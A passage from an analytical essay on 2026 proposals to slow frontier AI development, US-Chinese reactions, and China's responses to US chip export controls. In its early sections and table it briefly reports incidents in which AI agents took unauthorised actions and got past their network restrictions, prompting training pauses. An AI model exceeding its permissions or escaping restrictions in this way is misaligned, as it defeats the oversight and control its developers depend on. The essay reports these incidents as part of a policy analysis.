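- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
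- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. It lets outsiders check on the company but does not slow the company down.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within an hour. Altman followed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, did so that evening. Their posts, as quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), give no date or target for a slowdown.

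On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions, and the company paused training and evaluation of its newest models. ChatGPT and the services OpenAI sells to developers kept running, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training"). OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

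In a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build better ones (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

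Most of this was talk. Four measures actually stopped some work:

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Unauthorised actions by its agents |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability |
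| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its newest models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent that got past its network restrictions |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

(Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend.)

Every delay except Anthropic's in November followed an accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to set up serious preventive controls.

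Even the longest of these delays is small compared with the speed of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, a company working at double speed would lose about 12% of that year's progress (46 weeks of work instead of 52). It would still make 77% more progress than the year before (46 × 2 = 92, against 52).

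### Reactions in the United States

President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's September essay, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. He accepted that some "guardrails" were possible but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Congress was divided and did nothing (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The White House later moved towards Amodei's first step, however. Its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

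David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would only let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, writing that waiting for the government would show they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic partly met this challenge by delaying training, because giving up six weeks is a sacrifice that helps show it is sincere.

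Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. After OpenAI's August pause, some Chinese internet users suspected that a company could blame safety when a training run was going badly. A shortage of compute is another possible motive. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman told staff in September that he might seek a joint pause with competitors, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was so heavy.

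The heavy demand also suggests that customers were not leaving OpenAI because of the accidents or the pauses. Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, so one day's price is weak evidence of how investors would view a longer pause.

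Other American developers immediately made statements similar to Amodei's, but it is hard to find a step that one of them took because another had slowed down. OpenAI paused in September, eight days after Altman endorsed the essay, but it did so because of an accident. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits appeared on the same day as Anthropic's delay, so it was probably not a response to the delay.

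OpenAI proposed basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and warned that companies could get round such a limit by shifting to more reinforcement learning.

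### How Beijing read the call

Amodei's September essay combined the slowdown with measures against China. He wanted the US government to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools out of China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely. He asked for these measures because he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so anything that holds China back gives them more time.

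Chinese officials focused on the part of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's AI slowdown plan that would curb China's AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the commerce ministry took it as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony". The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricts China's access to compute.

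The AI rivalry between the United States and China resembles Jervis's deep security dilemma. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. If Beijing feels the same about an American lead, a plan that depends on preserving that lead cannot reassure Beijing, even if the plan's author sincerely cares about safety.

There were other reasons for suspicion besides the chip restrictions. Days before the essay, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. The commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University had already described Anthropic's June proposal as part of a broader strategy that included defence work and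 political advocacy. The July statement does not mention chips, so Beijing's response to it would help show whether a statement without chip restrictions also draws suspicion.

Amodei was addressing both Beijing and Washington in the same essay, so a sentence that reassured one could alarm the other. If he had left the restrictions out, the essay might have been better received in Beijing but worse in Washington, where Trump and Sacks were already objecting that China would catch up.

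China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but said all parties should work together on AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Neither said China would speed up because American companies were slowing down.

The Huawei chairman Eric Xu came closest to saying so, but he gave a different reason. Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, quotes him as saying that American developers have so much compute that they may perceive risks Chinese developers cannot. Chinese developers may therefore need to speed up "to the level that they could also feel the risks". Xu added that China had to balance AI development against managing the risks. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agreed with the premise that people in American laboratories may see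 more dangerous things, because their models are more advanced.

Xu argues that China should speed up because it is behind, a reason that would apply whether or not anyone in America slowed down. In terms of reaction functions, he describes a response to the gap and to China's own capability, not to America's latest move. His reasoning suggests that Chinese developers might slow down once they catch up and see the risks for themselves. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it gains if Chinese developers build faster. And Xu was giving advice, not reporting what any developer had done.

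After Trump and Xi Jinping's scheduled meeting on 24 September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help each government tell an accident from an attack, but it would not slow AI development on either side or let either government check the other's training runs.

### Were China's autumn releases a reaction?

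Two Chinese companies released strong models soon after the September essay. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Bloomberg called Alibaba's model a "riposte to US rivals" in its headline.

The two companies probably didn't begin their models in response to the slowdown calls. Moonshot released its model 41 days after Amodei's essay, and a large model usually takes months to plan, train and test. Moonshot was also already releasing models frequently, with Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a reasoning version that November, long before the American companies discussed slowing down. The calls could still have affected the final weeks, for instance if a company cut its testing short to release sooner.

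Moonshot seems to have given up some capability for safety. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This is evidence against the claim that developers in China have no safety concerns, though the model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which got 33%.

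Competitors had little chance to exploit the American pauses. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses after it had resumed most of the work. OpenAI announced its September pause on the 25th and ended it six days later. Anthropic's six-week delay is the first that competitors have known about while weeks of it remained. They had known for only about a week when Amodei discussed a pause again in December.

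Release dates alone would not show whether rivals had reacted to a longer slowdown. Suppose Chinese developers had been releasing a new model every 120 days and, after American companies slowed down, began releasing one every 90. The interval would be 25% shorter, but it might have shrunk anyway because AI is also speeding up AI research. If developers in a third country that had no reason to react cut their interval from 120 days to 96, the common trend would account for 20 of the 25 percentage points, leaving at most five for a reaction to the slowdown. With only a few releases a year, those five could easily be due to chance.

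Companies' earlier decisions would be better evidence. Researchers would need to know when each training run began, how much compute the company ordered before and after the American announcement, and whether it shortened its safety tests. Minutes or memos that mention the American slowdown would be better still. Companies keep most of this secret, so the evaluators Amodei wants inside American companies would be useful inside Chinese ones too.

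### Would slowing down alone give away the lead?

The case against a unilateral slowdown applies even if rivals don't speed up. If one developer stops and the others carry on, they will eventually overtake it. The least careful of them may then build the most dangerous systems, while the developer that stopped loses its influence and its access to the newest models for safety research.

Anthropic changed its rules because of how it expected competitors to respond to a pause. Until February 2026, it had a policy of pausing if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety measures. It then replaced that pledge with a more flexible policy, Semafor reported. The new policy document, quoted by PC Gamer, says that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". No pause had tested this prediction when Anthropic dropped the pledge.

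The argument implies a limit on how far a leader can slow down, but it doesn't show that the leader shouldn't slow down at all. In an invented example, a leader is nine months ahead, and both sides have been moving at the same speed. The table gives the time until the rival catches up.

| Rival's speed after the leader slows | If the leader stops | If the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | 11 months | 30 months |
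| Unchanged | 9 months | 18 months |
| 25% faster | 7 months | 12 months |

If the rival's speed does not change, a leader with a nine-month lead can fall nine months behind its original schedule before the rival catches up, whether it stops completely or works at half speed for 18 months. Amodei makes this point when he says democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. At half speed, the leader can fall only six months behind schedule if the rival speeds up by 25%, but 15 months if the rival slows by 20%. A leader that plans to slow down gradually therefore needs a good estimate of how the rival will react.

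Supporters of a slowdown reply that the leading side can use some of its lead to slow down. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the whole country slowed by six weeks, that would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. But a delay by Anthropic alone may not reduce the American lead at all, because OpenAI and Google can keep working. The more immediate threat to Anthropic is its American competitors, which are usually within a few months of it, so it has less room to delay than the country as a whole.

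A country can also use up its lead only once, so it matters when it slows down and whether people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

A second reply is that followers have less to copy when the leader slows down, as in Gan's model. Anthropic's statements give this some support. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic argued that the United States has a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models partly to smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and partly to distillation. The newsletter essay *America First* asks on similar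 grounds whether the United States could slow down alone, since the essay considers the United States the only country able to produce a frontier model.

If Chinese developers depend so heavily on American models and chips, they are less likely to overtake a slower America than its lead of six to 12 months suggests. It is hard to believe both that China's progress comes largely from copying and that China would race ahead with nobody to copy. However, the claim about copying comes from a company that competes with the Chinese developers, and nobody has published a reliable measure of how much they copy.

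The pauses of 2026 would have had little effect on copying, because distillation works on models that people can use. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running and its next releases on schedule. Followers would have less to copy only once the delays reached later products. A company that kept training but held back releases would immediately give followers less to copy, but it would not be slowing its own development.

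Some advocates think one company's example can lead others to follow. Amodei says that when Anthropic adopts a safety practice, it asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, but he gives no figures. Adopting a practice such as embedded evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its schedule. Gorbachev matched Bush's nuclear cuts in 1991, but he had his own reasons. OpenAI might likewise follow Anthropic in slowing down if it also needed time to secure its models or was short of compute.

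Most of the advocates in this episode don't want to stop alone. The July statement asks for tools to make a joint slowdown possible. Anthropic's June proposal required developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with compliance checks. The argument about losing the lead applies more to Senator Bernie Sanders' campaign to force a pause by law, because an American law would not by itself bind developers in China.

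On 6 December, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally. He said Anthropic should join a verifiable pause if the whole world, including China, agreed to one, according to Jeong (2026), in *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼* ("The US Alone Must Not Stop AI Development"). *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he called the chance of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". His statement is compatible with Anthropic's six-week training delay because the delay is much shorter than the American lead.

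In the route he considered more realistic, democracies would hold China back with export controls, better security and action against distillation, and China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens Communist Party rule. Beijing's reaction in September suggests that holding China back could make a formal agreement harder to reach. China could still limit its AI without one, since a government that fears for its power has a reason to restrain AI whatever its rivals do. But if Xu is right that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks, that restraint may not come until they have nearly caught up.

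## How did China respond to US chip export controls?

Amodei's plan relies on export controls to hold China back. The United States has used such controls against Chinese technology companies for years. China has responded by stockpiling, finding substitutes, retaliating and, most surprisingly, turning down chips that the US government was willing to let it buy.

### What the controls were supposed to do

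In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to sell it technology. A year later the department extended the requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped producing Huawei's designs.

The October 2022 rules barred sales to anyone in China of AI chips as capable as the A100, released in 2020 by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. They also barred sales of tools for making advanced chips. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

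*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), explains why US officials chose to restrict chips. China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so computing hardware is the one large American advantage. The compute used in leading training runs has also grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a chip shortage does more harm each year. In this reasoning, fewer chips mean less compute, which leads to weaker models or fewer users, and so to smaller gains for China's armed forces and economy. The ban on chipmaking tools is meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy.

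Nvidia responded first. It sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its banned chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them just within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover both, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that supply an AI processor with data fast enough to keep it busy.

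The second Trump administration then changed course several times. It halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which by McGuire's figures has over six times the H20's processing power, and from January 2026 officials reviewed applications case by case. In November 2026 they tightened the controls again, requiring a licence for chips in data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

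### Stockpiles, subsidies and rules about what to buy

Huawei stockpiled chips in the roughly four months before the TSMC ban took full effect. Chinese firms later did the same with memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that they bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls began. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and Epoch expects the supply to run out in 2026. Because of this stockpile, the memory controls looked nearly useless when judged by Huawei's 2025 output.

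China also used state money to support its chip industry. The national chip investment fund, which the government set up in 2014, raised its third and largest round in May 2024, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But money could not buy equipment that suppliers were barred from selling to China, and Chinese factories and data centres had long preferred foreign products when they could get them. So the government also pushed them to buy Chinese products. Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips, and in December that chipmakers adding capacity would have to buy at least half of their equipment domestically.

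These rules commit customers to products that may still be worse, a drawback of China's response that a chart of Huawei's rising sales would not show.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Most of Huawei's production now depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. In August 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone that ran on a 7-nanometre-generation SMIC chip. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations, with more transistors in the same area.) SMIC had no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, so it used older machines and exposed each fine layer several times. This method is slower, costs more and makes defects more likely.

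Epoch's estimates for 2026 show how much progress Huawei has made this way. An H100 equivalent is the processing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
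| Memory bandwidth of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 (the 950DT version) | 8 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much total compute, or 6% at the top of Epoch's margin of error. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 at perhaps half the price, and bandwidth often matters more than compute when a model is answering users.

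Huawei's output has nearly doubled since 2025, when it made about 800,000 chips, but much of the increase depends on memory that it cannot count on getting again. About a third of the 1.5 million chips use foreign HBM, with 430,000 using HBM stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years and 80,000 using newly smuggled HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, barely more than its 2026 total and about 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

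Factory yields, the share of chips that work, are a second limit. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its AI chips had reached almost 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Yield falls steeply as chips get bigger, since a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the piece and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch thinks this is why Huawei went from pieces of about 665 square millimetres in its 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. If 40% of the larger pieces had worked, the formula gives 58% for the smaller ones with no improvement in the factory at all. The price is a chip with less silicon in it. McGuire noticed that the 950 would have less processing power than the chip it replaced.

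In September 2026 Huawei announced that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early, but the earlier date does not show how many chips it can supply. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". SETN (2026), in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* ("China's Nvidia? Huawei Says Its AI Chip Will Launch Early"), reported that Huawei had cut the largest planned cluster of these chips from 15,488 to 4,096. Eric Xu conceded that the company could not meet demand even inside China. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but the shortage at home will leave it little to sell there for some time.

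### Getting more from weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its slower chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips in one fast network, where Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix could do about 1.7 times as many calculations as Nvidia's best rack of the time, while using about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, and each CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many as an Nvidia rack. McGuire calculated that even on aggressive assumptions Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

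Huawei planned to ship a larger cluster, with 8,192 chips, at the end of 2026, but its network cannot let all the chips exchange data at full speed. Epoch expects the cluster's performance to depend on how well software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well the software does this.

Software developers also had to adapt. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek estimated its cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and salaries. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time. Because the connections between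 H800s were slow, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication.

Only the last of these is clearly a response to the controls. Every developer wants cheaper training, and Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3 was about what one would expect given how fast costs were already falling across the industry. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. A shared improvement doesn't change the ratio between the two countries. But it helps China reach any fixed level of ability sooner, which is what matters if the worry is a particular dangerous capability rather than who is ahead.

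DeepSeek still depends on hardware despite its efficiency. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a later model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint.

Still, China's best models lag by less than Huawei's output would suggest. If American developers are six to 12 months ahead, as Amodei says, and training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, their lead equals about a two- to fourfold difference in training compute, whereas Nvidia's output is 25 times Huawei's. Distillation and chips that China got by other routes explain part of the difference. Companies short of chips can also give most of them to training and serve fewer customers. The shortage may therefore show more clearly in how widely Chinese firms can offer their models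 than in how good the best one is.

### Refusing the chips that Washington allowed

When Nvidia's H20 chip went back on sale in July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would get "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and told companies not to buy it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

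McGuire thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, since China was too short of compute to turn any away for long. The H200 was a far better chip, so its export to China tested this view. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first Chinese import licences followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Nvidia continued to forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

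By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for a story carried as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 is roughly equal to an H100 in processing power, and by that measure this stock would match two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 production. The figure may be too high, because AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports only $2.4 billion in licensed Nvidia sales to China for the quarter to late October. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, though most of the stock may not yet have appeared in Nvidia's accounts. Even 100,000 would provide more processing power than a month of Huawei's production. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these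 shipments and had no plans for more.

McGuire's explanation now looks weaker, though Beijing could still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It seems more likely that Beijing was rationing H200s to leave Huawei the customers it could serve. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for running finished models, the task for which Huawei's chips are closest to adequate.

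Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. An Nvidia H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million weaker Nvidia workstation cards, which needed no licence, for over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia had warned that buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they ordered.

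For a year or two, Beijing's own import policy has added to the shortage that Washington set out to create, so the response has a negative offset in the short run. Beijing is accepting less compute now in return for a stronger chip industry later. A planner who assumed that China would always want as much compute as it could get would have predicted the opposite.

### Retaliation

Unlike these responses, China's restrictions on mineral exports put pressure on Washington to lift the controls. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons, and nearly all of its gallium, which chipmakers use. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its memory chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States.

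China's larger steps came in 2025. In April, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some car factories soon ran short of magnets. When the H20 went back on sale in July, Lutnick described the decision as part of a deal over rare earths. At the end of September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth rules, which covered even goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and each side suspended its latest measure for a year. Less than six weeks later, Trump approved H200 sales to China.

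The dispute appears to have escalated and then ended in a bargain, but the minerals were not the only cause. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had lobbied for the H200 for months, and McGuire says that fear of Huawei as a competitor also influenced the decision. China imposed the April licences in response to tariffs, not chip controls. The episode does show that China could threaten a loss large enough to make the American government reconsider, and that its hold on rare earths gave it a way to respond that did not depend on SMIC.

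Beijing gained access to the H200 but left it unused, perhaps because it cared more about making chips than about having compute. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the chip component that Huawei was shortest of. If Beijing had cared most about having compute, it would have asked for chips instead.

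On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through websites or apps. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft is mild as retaliation, because American companies depend far less on Chinese AI than on Chinese magnets. It may do more to keep Chinese know-how in the country.

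### A protected market with too little to sell

Critics of the controls say they gave Huawei a captive market. Huang says Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips has gone from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, and TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to hold half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. A larger market gives a supplier more sales to pay for research and more customers to find faults. Epoch describes how customer feedback could improve Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips would move work to Huawei's Ascend chips and report problems, and Huawei would fix them and learn what its next chip needs. So far the effect is small, because developers still use Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

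McGuire interprets Huawei's position the opposite way, calling the company "evidence that the controls are working". In December 2025, McGuire forecast that Huawei would make between one and two million chips in 2026 and still produce no more than about 4% of Nvidia's compute. Epoch's later estimates of 1.5 million chips and just under 4% are consistent with both forecasts.

The two sides are measuring different things, since Huawei can take half of a market that the controls have shrunk. They also largely focus on different controls. The ban on selling AI chips sends customers to Huawei, but the bans on selling chipmaking tools and memory stop it from making enough chips for them. If the United States had banned only the sale of AI chips, the critics would probably be right by now. Their argument is therefore a good reason to worry about leaks in the equipment controls, but a weaker reason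 to sell China more chips.

Huawei's distance from Nvidia also doesn't by itself support McGuire's inference that the controls caused it, since companies in Europe, South Korea and Japan face no such restrictions and haven't matched Nvidia either. Epoch's account supports the inference better because it traces the shortfall to two things the controls cover, extreme ultraviolet machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC can't print denser chips without the machines, and Huawei is short of HBM because Chinese factories have only begun to make it and Samsung is no longer allowed to sell it to China.

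Epoch's projections to 2030 are bad for Huawei on performance and somewhat better on volume. Nvidia's best chip goes from about seven times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 to 17.5 times as fast in 2027, as Nvidia brings out new generations. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon in each package, but its first Ascend chip close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 is not due until late 2028. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. The overall gap, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), falls from almost 200 times to about 100.

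These comparisons cover only two companies. They leave out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and the American company Google, which makes its own AI chips. Chinese companies also use imported chips and rent compute abroad. The ratio between the two countries could therefore be quite different from 25 to one.

### How much would China have done anyway?

Much of what looks like a reaction to particular controls began before them. China set up its chip fund in 2014 and set official targets in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States put it on the Entity List, and SMIC was shipping simple 7-nanometre chips for mining bitcoin in 2021, a year before the October 2022 rules. But both chips came after the United States had nearly ruined ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, by banning American companies from selling to it earlier in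 2018. Whether the chips belong to the baseline therefore depends on which controls one is judging.

The change in buying is easier to attribute to the controls than the change in production. For years, Chinese data centres bought Nvidia's chips even though Huawei sold an AI chip and the government had a policy of self-sufficiency. They switched to Chinese chips when they couldn't get Nvidia's or when officials told them to. The controls have both helped and hindered Chinese production. They made Chinese toolmakers and memory firms more eager and better funded, but they also kept SMIC from receiving the extreme ultraviolet machine it had ordered from the Dutch company ASML in 2018. With that machine and others like it, SMIC might well be making better chips today than it can with all its subsidies.

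McGuire says China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. American cloud companies have since raised their spending to about seven times that of their Chinese competitors, partly because of the controls. A rough assumption is therefore that an unrestricted China would buy 10% to 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, or 2.3 to 4.6 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's entire production would replace 19% to 38% of these lost purchases, and less if, as seems certain, Huawei would have made some of those chips without the controls. Smuggling, renting and other Chinese chipmakers replace an unknown additional amount. To make up the rest, they would have to supply well over a million H100 equivalents a year between them, even if lost purchases were at the low end of the range and all of Huawei's output counted as a response to the controls.

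### Effects over two years and over ten

The October 2022 rules had modest effects for the first two years, because Chinese companies bought H800s and Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips and Samsung memory. The chip shortage became severe later, and Epoch expects the years after 2026 to be hard for Huawei because its stockpile will be gone and Chinese memory production will still be small.

In an optimistic case from Epoch, new factories let China devote 18 times as much manufacturing capacity to HBM by 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, at least 13 times its current output but no more than 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028. Beyond 2030, the outlook is much more uncertain. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, and the first Ascend with this design is due in 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025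 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had yet to make a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

A policy that cuts China's compute heavily in 2027 may leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2036 than it would have had without the policy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when a lead in compute matters most. Amodei thinks it matters most in the next few years, and on that view the United States should accept a tougher competitor in the 2030s in return for a lead now. If AI changes the balance of power over decades, the United States might lose more from a self-sufficient rival that sells chips worldwide than it gained from the delay. Supporters and opponents of the controls are often disagreeing about this timing when they seem to be disagreeing about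 Huawei.

### Why selling chips again may not reverse the response

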